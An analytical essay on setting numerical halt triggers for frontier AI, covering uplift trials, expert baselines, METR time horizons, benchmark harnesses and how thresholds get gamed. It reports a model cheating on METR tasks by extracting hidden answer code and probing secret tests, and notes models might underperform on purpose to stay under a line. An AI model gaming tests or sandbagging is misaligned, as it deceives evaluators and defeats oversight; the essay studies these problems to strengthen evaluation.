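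A developer that must prove its model is safe will want as many trial participants as it can afford. If it may instead continue until somebody proves danger, it benefits from doubt, so it has little reason to pay for a large trial and will be content with 50 participants. A treaty that puts the burden of proof on regulators should therefore set a minimum trial size or a minimum chance of detecting the effect of concern.

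A halt trigger should also specify whether training continues while results are pending. Hong and colleagues finished collecting data in August 2025 and published in February 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models during the eight-week study, and the researchers added them, so the AI group's tools changed partway through. Those models are now well over a year old, and the result is weak evidence about their successors.

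Even a large, fast trial would be open to interpretation. The researchers supplied the materials and the laboratory, and the participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one project, so a real novice would face obstacles they did not. But the participants couldn't study outside the sessions and had only four hours of training in using AI. In the AI group, 40% never showed the models a picture of their work. Someone with a year and more practice with the models might get much more help from them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

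### Cheaper tests

Companies can't run an eight-week trial for every model. OpenAI begins with automated tests that have "indicative thresholds", scores it has chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability level. There are therefore numbers underneath "meaningful assistance", but OpenAI doesn't publish them in its framework, and they don't bind it, because the company combines them with a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. (How companies have reached these judgments in practice is a separate question.)

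The easiest of these tests to run is a set of questions written by experts, which a developer can finish in an afternoon. Leading models already outscore human experts on several of these sets. But the questions don't test whether a novice could get useful answers from a model or do the hands-on work. They use experts' technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. Hong and colleagues chose models that scored high on tests like these, yet participants with access to them completed the core sequence no more often than those without. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

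In its 2026 framework, OpenAI makes much the same point as Righetti, that some tests can help rule out that a model could give meaningful assistance with a weapon but cannot prove that it could. The best models now score so highly on question sets that these tests can no longer rule it out.

In red-teaming, experts try to get dangerous help from a model directly. Unlike a fixed list of questions, this method lets them follow up on promising answers, and they may find abilities that nobody thought to test. But experts know what to ask, so they may get help that a novice would never reach. Red-teaming also usually lacks a control group, so a red team can report that the model gave good advice without knowing whether a search engine would have given the same advice.

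Some researchers still use a control group but, instead of laboratory work, have participants write a plan that experts grade. This shows whether a model improves people's plans, but many people in the trial must have had a reasonable plan and failed to carry it out. A few earlier studies did use a laboratory, but with ten participants or fewer, they could detect only a very large effect.

Another option is to ask experts how much a model would help. Hong and colleagues describe a companion survey in which biology experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the unaided group and 27% of the AI group would finish. Their forecast would have crossed a cut-off of 2, but the planned comparison in the trial gave a ratio below 1. This is only one case, and the trial was too small to prove the forecast ratio wrong. But the respondents overestimated the unaided rate by a factor of nearly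 two, which is a bad sign for any text that relies on experts to recognise "meaningful" help.

As work without AI becomes rarer, Jackson and colleagues expect that trials with recruited volunteers may be the only way left to estimate uplift.

### Would a false number be worse?

The trial supports the complaint by Jackson and colleagues that "meaningful uplift" is too vague to enforce without a number. Hong and colleagues also find no consensus on what the phrase means. "Meaningful" is vague enough that a company could cite the trial as proof that its models give no meaningful assistance, since the planned comparison found no significant difference, while a critic could cite the 85.5% probability that AI helps to argue the opposite.

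One objection to numerical thresholds is that a wrong number would be worse than an accurate qualitative description. Microsoft's reason for using qualitative thresholds, that the understanding of these risks is still "nascent and evolving", is consistent with this objection, and the trial gives it some support. Suppose a drafter in early 2025 had relied on the researchers' planning assumptions and required training to halt once 20% of aided novices could finish the core sequence. That limit would have seemed strict because the researchers expected 18.8% of unaided novices to finish. Only 6.6% did, so a model could have tripled novices' chances without reaching the limit, and its developer could have cited the number as evidence of safety.

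This is a good argument against choosing a cut-off before anyone has run a trial. It is a much weaker defence of "meaningful", because a drafter who doesn't know the unaided rate can still decide whether the cut-off is a ratio or a difference, who has the burden of proof, and how large the trial must be. The results also showed that the planning assumption of 18.8% was wrong, so the next trial can use a better one, but no result could have shown that "meaningful" was set too high.

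## Should the line be set against human experts or at a fixed score?

An uplift trial takes months because people have to do the work with the model's help. Giving the model and some experts the same test and comparing their scores is much quicker. A drafter can then set the line where the model beats the experts, or at a fixed score, such as 50%, regardless of how the experts do.

A line can be vague or exact whether it is based on human experts or on a score. OpenAI's framework lists a "superhuman research-scientist agent" as one of two signs that AI self-improvement has become critical, but it doesn't name a test. A more exact comparison with people would be "scores higher than the average of these 30 virologists on these 300 questions", which two testers would apply in the same way. A score-based line can be fairly exact, such as "above 50% on LiveCodeBench", or it can leave almost everything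 to the reader, such as "very high scores on advanced coding tests".

A fixed score is also hard to interpret without knowing how people do on the same test. For MMLU, the test in PauseAI's proposal, Hendrycks and colleagues reported that crowd workers without special training got 34.5%, and estimated that specialists would get about 89.8%. A score of 50% is therefore far below specialist level on MMLU, but on a test of practical virology it is more than twice what virologists score.

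### The virologists who scored 22%

Jasper Götting and colleagues published that test, the Virology Capabilities Test, in April 2025. Dozens of virologists with doctorates helped write its 322 questions about problems that come up in virology laboratories. For a human baseline, virologists answered questions from their own sub-fields, using the internet but not language models, and averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the best model the researchers tested, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists. A few months later, xAI reported about 60% for Grok 4.

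The experts' average score is low partly because of how the test is scored. Each question lists several statements, and a candidate must pick out every true one to get any credit. If a question has five statements and a virologist judges each correctly 74% of the time, the chance of getting all five right is 0.74⁵, or about 22%, so an expert can know a good deal and still fail most of the questions.

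A trigger of "better than expert virologists" would need to specify which expert score counts. o3 easily beat the average in April 2025, but it may not have beaten the best individual score, because 6% of the virologists did at least as well. A real weapons programme would employ a panel of experts, which might have scored higher still by pooling its answers.

The line also depends on which questions are used. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with 279 questions, of which 172 need images, and gives the experts' average on the text-only part as 21.1%. That is close to the full average, but the text-only part has only 107 questions, so a model exactly as good as the experts could score from about 13% to 29% by luck. If a regulator stopped training at the first score above 21.1%, whether a test halted such a model would be more or less a matter of chance.

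### When 100% means two people

The ARC-AGI puzzle tests compare models with ordinary people instead of experts. ARC-AGI-2 tested more than 400 members of the public in person, and paid them for taking part and for each puzzle they solved. It kept only the puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. The reported human score of 100% therefore means that each puzzle was solved by someone. The average participant solved about 60%.

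Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%, between the two figures. It is better than a typical participant and worse than the best of several people on each puzzle. Both comparisons are fair, but a halt trigger has to use one of them. Solim LeGris and colleagues found the same gap when they tested 1,729 people on the original ARC puzzles. Participants averaged 64% on the harder half, but 790 of the 800 puzzles were each solved by at least one person.

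ARC-AGI-3 compares how many actions people and models need to solve a small game. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level, on average, than the people who solved them. Its overall score was 99.9% in a harness that rival developers can't use, and 62.7% in the organisers' standard one. The human baseline was the same for both scores, so a drafter who defines that baseline carefully still has to specify the harness.

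### Hours as a unit

METR's time horizon uses human working time as its unit of measurement. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a critical post on LessWrong, describes the hope that it could serve as an "omnibenchmark", a way to compare almost any model on almost any task.

METR explains the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do a set of tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. METR sets each task's length at the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the task's length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that predicted chance is 50%.

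Counting only successful attempts can make hard tasks look too short. If two people finish in ten hours and three give up after thirty, the recorded length is ten hours. METR thinks a larger error makes tasks look too long, because its contractors are new to each project, while a professional doing similar work at a job already knows it. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that the whole measurement relies on a very small and biased sample of METR's peers.

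The sample of human times is smallest for long tasks, where a halt trigger would most depend on it. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, 31 of them were eight hours or longer. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. Enlarging the collection also changed the measured horizons of models that were themselves unchanged. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. If a treaty defined its line by METR's horizon without specifying the edition of the task collection, a new edition could put a model over the line or back under it.

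### Two months for a conference paper

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a 2026 LessWrong post, proposes using METR's horizon as a halt trigger. It criticizes OpenAI's two conditions for a halt over self-improvement, which are a superhuman research scientist or the sustained fivefold speed-up. OpenAI defines neither "superhuman" nor the amount of progress that counts as a generation.

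The post also argues that the second condition comes far too late. Six months at five times the usual speed amounts to 30 months of ordinary progress, and the post's rough estimate of the total is three years. (Anthropic used a factor of two.) OpenAI also doesn't have to convince anyone else. In the system card for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, self-improvement is the only tracked category without testing by an outside group.

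The proposed replacement is to halt when an independent body determines that METR's 50% horizon has crossed two months. The author reasons that a good researcher without AI needs about two months to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, will accept. The figure isn't based on a survey, and the author calls it somewhat arbitrary and perhaps too permissive. The author cares more that the commitment is concrete and made in advance. When a reader asked in the comments why not stop now, the reply was that a line in the future is more politically acceptable.

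This is close to a level-four trigger. It specifies a measure, a cut-off, a decider and an action, but not when training may resume. It also doesn't define a month. METR counts working hours, and *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* counts a working month as 167 of them, so two months would be 334 hours. By May 2026 METR's best reading was about 16 hours. To reach 334, the horizon has to grow by a factor of 21, or about 4.4 doublings. At one doubling every four months, that would take about a year and a half, so the trigger would be met in autumn 2027.

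The post gives a longer estimate, roughly two years, even though it assumes a faster doubling time of 3.5 months. One way to reach two years is to count two months as 60 days of 24 hours, or 1,440 hours. The author may simply have rounded generously, but the two readings are more than half a year apart:

| Starting point | Doubling time | Time until 334 hours | Time until 1,440 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
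| 16 hours, spring 2026 | 4 months | 17.5 months | 26 months |
| 16 hours, spring 2026 | 3.5 months | 15 months | 23 months |
| 40 hours, September 2026 | 3.6 months | 11 months | 19 months |

The last row uses newer figures from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take people about a working week. On the working-hours reading, that row also gives a date in the second half of 2027. However, the forecast depends heavily on the trend used. METR's January figures include a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024 and 196 days for the whole period since 2019. Growth from 16 hours to 334 hours would take 13 months at the first rate and 28 months at the second.

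### Could anyone read the trigger?

In May 2026 METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A two-month trigger adopted then would have had a cut-off about 20 times that limit. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the tasks as nearly saturated, meaning the best models solved almost all of them. To place a model on the scale, testers need tasks that it fails as well as tasks that it passes.

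Measurements were imprecise even below 16 hours. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66. The top of that range is about 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings. At four months per doubling, that equals 15 months of progress, nearly as long as the whole wait for the two-month line. A trigger would therefore need to specify whether the best estimate counts or one end of the interval. For Opus 4.6, the lower end was 1.3 doublings below the best estimate, so waiting for the lower end to cross two months could delay the halt by about five months.

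METR published an update in November with tasks estimated to be much longer, so the 16-hour notice describes the old collection. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who wrote the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, add in the rest of its title that measuring these capabilities is becoming harder, which suggests that the problem remains. A reading of about a working week is still only an eighth of the 334-hour cut-off. Nobody has shown that METR can now measure a horizon that long, so the trigger still lacks a working measurement method.

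Other estimates differ greatly. *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026), a blog post, mentions unnamed "other studies" that suggest a horizon of 17 weeks or more. If 17 weeks is right, AI is already well past the two-month line, but if one week is right, the line is most of a year away. The independent body in the LessWrong proposal would have to choose between such estimates, even though a numerical trigger was meant to avoid that choice.

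Money could solve part of this. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR assumed a rate of $150 an hour for skilled engineers in another project. At that rate, one person's attempt at a 334-hour task costs about $50,000. Three people on each of 30 such tasks would cost $4.5 million, and more if many of them failed. That is a lot for a non-profit but very little for a group of governments deciding whether to halt a multi-billion-dollar industry. The attempts would also take at least two months, and the models' horizons would grow by about 40% in that time at the recent rate.

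Someone would also have to be required to run the tests. METR warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record, and it gives no horizon for some prominent models. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5's capabilities on five chosen tasks and stated that the work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance" with Anthropic's thresholds. METR (2026) also found that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating.

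### Two months of what?

The trigger's justification is the time it takes to write a conference paper, but even a perfect measurement of METR's horizon would be based on a different kind of work. METR uses self-contained technical tasks that a computer can mark. A researcher writing a paper has no clear instructions and has to find a question worth asking, abandon ideas that don't work and persuade reviewers that the answer matters.

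METR's November update included some tasks of this sort. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So a model could have a two-month horizon on tasks with clear answers and still be unable to produce the paper.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Their 50% horizon on this work would therefore be a few hours at most, compared with about a week on METR's tasks. At an 80% success rate, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts extrapolations of METR's chart at 33 times OpenAI's internal figure. If the trigger were based on OpenAI's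 tasks, the line would be at least six doublings away, compared with about three on METR's.

This gap makes METR's horizon a poor measure of whether AI can already do a researcher's job. It does less damage to the LessWrong proposal as a safety measure. If models reach two months on tidy tasks well before they can do two months of real research, the halt comes early, which presumably suits the proposal's aim. But a company told to stop would point out that its model can't do the research that justified the line. The treaty would be easier to defend if its drafters said from the start that the horizon was an early warning.

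Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, also calls the 50% threshold arbitrary and a low bar. An employee who failed at half of all assignments would soon be fired. This objection is weaker for a halt trigger, because a company can run a model ten times and keep the attempt that works, if it can tell which one did. But METR reports that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Ten attempts would probably help only with the last group, raising the success rate to perhaps two-thirds.

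### Which experts, and how hard did they try?

The great advantage of a human comparison is that people understand it. A minister who doesn't know what to make of a model's 43.8% on a virology test will understand that it beat 94% of virologists. The comparison also makes a halt easier to justify to the company that has to obey it, since "the model can do what our experts can't" is a better reason than "we picked 50%".

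Comparisons with human experts can be misunderstood, however. METR explains that its time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the model runs, but a two-month horizon sounds like a model working alone for two months. In the test behind "better than virologists", the virologists and the model only answered questions, but the phrase suggests skill at laboratory work. A broader comparison with people can also contradict a narrow one. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, her employer. None met the standard Epoch expects of its staff, including the two that led Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

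People with an interest in the result can also move the human score. A company that wants a high line can recruit the best experts, give them a week and pay a bonus for each right answer, while a campaigner who wants a low line can hire tired graduate students at a flat fee. Both can honestly report that they tested experts. ARC-AGI-2's organisers paid for each solved puzzle, which encourages effort. METR asks for speed, which is reasonable for measuring time but would be an odd way to measure the most an expert can do.

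Researchers have started to set standards for human baselines. In 2025 Kevin Wei and colleagues checked 115 published baselines and found many shortcomings in their methods and reporting. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers, requires developers to state how many people took part in a baseline, what qualifications they had and how the developer recruited them. Developers must also describe the testing conditions and any important differences between the human test and the AI's. Those without a human baseline must explain why and give another point of reference.

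These rules would reveal when a human baseline was set by tired graduate students. The drafter would still have to choose between the average expert and the best one, and that choice depends on the danger. The average is about right if the worry is that a model could give a novice the help of a typical virologist. For a model that might replace the specialists in a state weapons programme, as in Anthropic's later wording, the drafter would want to use the best expert.

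Good human baselines are also slow and expensive to produce, which creates a strong temptation to take shortcuts. The Decoder reports that METR wanted to estimate the human effort behind improvements in a contest to train a small language model quickly, so it interviewed two leading contributors and also asked Claude Opus 4.6 for estimates. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work per 1% gain in speed. The agreement is reassuring, though METR stressed that the number was very uncertain. Still, part of the human baseline came from an AI model, and under a treaty that model's developer might have a stake in the result.

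A fixed score avoids most of these problems. It needs no human test, and a cut-off of 50% stays the same even if the pool of virologists changes. The drawback is that nobody can explain why the cut-off should be 50% rather than 45% or 60%, so every company whose model exceeds it will ask for 60%.

### When the experts use AI too

A rule that halts development when a model does "better than expert virologists using their usual tools" could fail to stop anything, however capable the models became. In 2021 those tools were textbooks, journals and a search engine. Today many virologists would also ask a language model, so the human score rises with each new model. If the virologists can use the same model that is being tested, the model beats them only if they make its answers worse.

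The Virology Capabilities Test barred its human experts from using AI, which keeps the line fixed for a while. But groups without AI are getting harder to assemble, and a test that bans it becomes a less fair measure of expertise. A programmer who has spent five years working with AI may be slow without it, as an accountant would be without a spreadsheet. Human times would then get longer, and a model could gain months on METR's scale without improving.

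OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 keeps the line fixed, but someone has to recreate 2021 conditions for each trial. It is simpler to test the experts once, without AI, and write their result into the rule as a number. The virology line would then stay at 22.1% on a stated set of questions, even once all virologists used AI. The drafters could explain where this fixed score came from, and they could even double it and explain why. This looks like the best option for a test whose questions stay the same.

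It doesn't work as well for time horizons, because each generation of models has to be tested on longer tasks, and somebody has to time people on those too. Governments that want a two-month trigger would benefit from collecting the human times now, while they can still find researchers willing to spend two months on a problem without AI.

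## How could a precise threshold be gamed or misread?

A rule that halts development at a fixed test score gives companies a reason to score low, when they normally want to score high. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page that launched the model in September 2026, advertises 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. If a treaty had halted training at 50% on any of these, OpenAI would have stood to lose billions of dollars by scoring 50% instead of 49%. People usually worry that companies inflate their benchmark results, for example by training on the questions, but under a halt trigger the worry is that companies would lower their results so they could continue development.

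According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart noticed in 1975 that statistical patterns in the economy tended to break down when a central bank tried to use them to guide policy. Similarly, when English emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours, a suspicious number of patients left in the last few minutes before the limit. For now, a low test score usually means that a model can't do the tasks, because its developer tried hard to get a high one. If developers benefit from low scores, a low score may only mean that the developer didn't try to get a high one.

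A developer can game a threshold by holding down a test score or building something that falls just short of the limit, and a government can do so by moving the threshold or counting in its own companies' favor. A test can also give the wrong answer when nobody is cheating, because of bad luck or bad questions. A regulator needs to know which of these has happened, since a longer test corrects for luck but does little about a developer who deliberately scores low.

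### Building to just below the line

Companies have very little experience with numerical halt triggers, so the best-documented case comes from US export controls. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chips that met two conditions. They had to score at least 4,800 on a measure of processing performance, which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both, and the company had about $400 million in quarterly sales to China at risk, according to Fortune (2023).

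Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a chip called the A800. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* reports that it exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second and that its other main specifications matched or nearly matched the A100's. Nvidia also adapted its newer H100 into the H800, again with a transfer rate below the limit.

This was legal, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. The slower link was a drawback for buyers, because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly during a large training run. But the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that writes these rules, was not satisfied, because it believed that such chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

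Building to just below a threshold is gaming only if the result is about as dangerous as what the threshold forbids. A developer under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would presumably plan runs of 9.9 × 10²³, and the drafters could hardly object to that. The A800 was a problem because Nvidia could escape the export rule by giving up performance that its customers mostly didn't need.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the condition on data exchange and added a limit on performance density, which is performance divided by the area of the chip. The new limit was meant to "preempt future workarounds", according to the bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). Without it, a buyer who couldn't get one powerful chip could have combined several weaker ones. CSET thinks officials wanted to lower the performance limit from 4,800 to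 1,600, but doing only that would have caught gaming chips and discontinued models. Instead, a data-centre chip above 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92. Officials had set that threshold just below the density of a particular product, the A100, which was 6.04 according to Rhodium Group's *All In*.

The change from "and" to "or" is the more useful one for anyone drafting a halt trigger. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia avoided the rule by failing the condition that was easier to fail. From 2023, the rule covered any chip that exceeded either limit. PauseAI's proposal already uses "or", with three separate limits.

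Using several measures makes a rule harder to follow. Companies had complained that only a small group of experts could fully understand the 2022 rule, and that others would refuse legitimate sales to be safe. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), officials disagreed but simplified some of the calculations. They also added a second tier of chips, which exporters must report before shipping, and an exemption for most chips not "designed or marketed" for data centres. The rule's numerical limits are given to two decimal places, but officials and lawyers may have to read a company's press releases to apply that phrase.

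The revision also took a year. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in that time. Nvidia also designed its next chip for China, the H20, to stay under the new limit. It scored 2,368 on the performance measure, and a chip of its density would have entered the reporting tier at 2,400. Rhodium Group pointed out that any high-end chipmaker selling to China would have to weigh the risk of the bureau changing its numbers again after seeing the industry's workarounds. That uncertainty discourages companies from designing chips to fall just under the limit, but it also removes some of the predictability that a number was supposed to give them.

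Chinese companies also had a way round that didn't need a special chip. They couldn't legally buy the most advanced chips, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that they could apparently rent time on them in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. In November 2026 the bureau responded by requiring a licence for chips that exporters know will go to data centres serving such customers on a large scale. The cut-off is 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s, which could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP within weeks.

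The rule counts linked data centres as one to stop operators from splitting the work between buildings. On the day the rule took effect, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advised operators to check whether their sites might be counted this way, and to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. This is ordinary legal advice, and lawyers would give AI developers the same kind about a halt trigger.

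### When a government moves the line

Governments can change a threshold as well as evade it. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began to judge applications for licences to sell certain chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The rule applies to chips with a performance below 21,000, more than four times the 2022 limit, and names Nvidia's H200 as an example. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the change followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive. Its conditions include independent testing and a cap on shipments to China at half the quantity sold to US customers.

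The bureau justified the change by citing the benefits of American leadership in AI. It may have been right, and it acted openly, so "gaming" is probably too strong a word. But the H200 was still just as useful for training. A government that had signed a halt treaty would face similar lobbying from its own developers, and it could give in less openly. For example, if its own institute ran the tests, the institute could choose easy questions or stop testing after the first low score.

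MIRI's draft deals with this by requiring the United States and China to agree on any lasting change to the limits, but that makes the limits hard to tighten. Countries could also let each other's inspectors repeat the tests. Those inspectors would need access to the world's most valuable models, however, and a government that feared espionage would have an excuse to refuse.

### One model, twelve scores

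A developer can change a benchmark score a great deal without touching the model. In September 2026 the organisers of ARC-AGI-3 tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. Their standard one is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six settings of how hard the model reasons:

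| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If a treaty set the threshold at 50%, Astra would exceed it in nine of the twelve tests. A company that wanted to continue could report the 38.6% score and truthfully add that it had used the organisers' own harness at a medium setting. It could not claim that a higher score was too expensive to obtain, since the 99.9% run cost about $19,000, less than the 62.7% run at about $26,000.

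Readers can misread a score even when the company does nothing to mislead them. After Astra's launch, many reports compared its 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, while Astra's did not, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still an enormous increase, but an official who relied on the headlines would have thought Astra had passed the threshold by much more than it had.

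Sol's low score had puzzled OpenAI two months earlier. Staff watched the model play, noticed that it seemed to have forgotten its plans, and found that the standard harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. The harness also dropped the oldest moves from long games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

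OpenAI investigated because it wanted a higher score. If there had been a halt trigger at 30%, its staff would have had every reason to accept 13.3% and attribute it to the model. This is the most damaging effect of the reversed incentive, because a company can benefit without dishonesty, simply by no longer looking for reasons why a score is too low. A model might also underperform on purpose, and then even an honest developer could report a score that is too low.

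The usual remedy is to specify the elicitation effort in the rule, naming a harness, reasoning setting and budget, so that two testers would get similar results. But a fixed harness goes out of date, and it can miss much of what a model can do, as the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness shows. ARC Prize uses that harness because it treats every company alike, which makes sense for comparing models. A halt trigger, however, should count the highest score that anyone can get, since a thief or a hostile government will use whatever software works best.

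A rule could therefore require testers to try several harnesses and report the best result. All twelve Astra runs cost about $360,000, which a frontier developer can easily afford. The harder problem is that the best harness may belong to the developer. OpenAI built the features that brought Astra to 99.9% for its customers, and regulators could require tests to use the software the company sells. They would have more trouble finding out about a better version the company kept for its own researchers.

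### Does a successful cheat count?

Testers also have to decide what counts as a success. When METR (2026) measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it hid code in its intermediate submissions to uncover the secret tests.

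METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting those attempts as successes raised the horizon to over 270 hours, while discarding them gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Discarding them also removed all the data on several long tasks. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

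If a treaty had set the threshold at 40 hours, Sol would be under it by METR's usual rule and over it by the other two. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about four and a half doublings, or 18 months of progress at one doubling every four months. So a clause about cheating, which negotiators might leave to a technical annex, could matter more than a cut-off they had argued over for years.

METR's usual rule of counting cheats as failures makes sense for measuring honest work, but in a halt trigger it would give a model that cheats more a shorter time horizon and make it look safer. Counting cheats as successes could halt a model because it found a bug in the test. It would be better to repair the tasks and run them again, but this takes time, and a treaty would need to specify whether training stops in the meantime.

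METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend, and concluded that Sol was not far ahead of existing models and had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement. METR therefore decided by judgement, even though it had a numerical scale.

An outside tester like METR can check a company's evaluation of its own model, but the company may still have power over what the tester publishes. OpenAI gave METR access that ordinary customers did not have, to the model's raw reasoning and to a version called "railfree". However, METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. It also acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private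 information, and it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

These terms are acceptable while little depends on the result. If a test could stop a company's main business, the company might withhold the raw reasoning or look for a more agreeable tester. A treaty would have to give testers a legal right of access, pay them from public funds and let them publish without permission. Companies would reasonably object that each additional tester increases the risk of someone stealing their secrets.

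### Wrong answers in the answer key

A threshold can be misread because the test behind it is faulty. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems on which AI developers had competed for well over a year. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had checks that rejected correct solutions. A model that wrote correct code every time could therefore lose up to 16 percentage points. The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores.

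FrontierMath had similar trouble. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI issued a corrected version after finding errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43, so each problem is now worth 2.3 percentage points. Correcting a single question could move a model that is close to a cut-off across it, in either direction.

Developers have helped to find such errors because faulty questions lower their scores. Under a halt trigger, a company would report the questions that its model got right by accident and keep quiet about correct answers that the checker rejected. The reported errors would all be real, but each correction would lower the score. To balance this, someone without a stake in the result would have to audit a random sample of questions, including those that nobody has complained about.

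Keeping test questions secret is the standard protection against leaks, and it also makes it harder to train a model to fail a particular test. But outsiders can't check secret questions. Most of FrontierMath is private, and its errors went uncorrected for about a year and a half. Secrecy may not be the reason, because SWE-bench Verified was public and its faults lasted about as long. Secrecy also depends on the people who run the test. Each time they test a model on a company's servers, the company could record the questions, so the testers need either new questions each time or control of the servers.

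### The lowest of four runs

Even with perfect questions and an honest developer, luck affects the test result. For example, METR's estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ranged from 75 to 350 minutes, so METR could not have determined from it whether the model was over a four-hour threshold.

Suppose training must stop when a model scores 50% or more on a 100-question test, and a company has a model that would get 55% of all possible questions of this kind right. The model's score on any particular 100 questions will typically be about five points above or below 55%. About 13% of the time, it will score below 50%, and training could continue.

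Now suppose the company runs the test four times, with fresh questions each time, and reports only the lowest score. The chance that a single run reaches the line is about 0.865, so the chance that all four do is 0.865⁴, or about 56%. The company therefore has about a 44% chance of at least one score below the line. It could say that the other three runs were trials of the equipment. A rule that let companies appeal and take the test again, up to three times, would give the same odds. (If the company repeated the same 100 questions, the scores would vary less, because models tend to pass or fail the same ones each time.)

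It's easy to prevent this by making companies register each run in advance and report the average of all runs. The four runs then amount to one test with 400 questions, and the model's chance of avoiding the halt trigger falls to about 2%. But good questions are hard to produce. Even the virology test has only 322, and 40 would be a lot for a test made up of tasks that each take a person two months.

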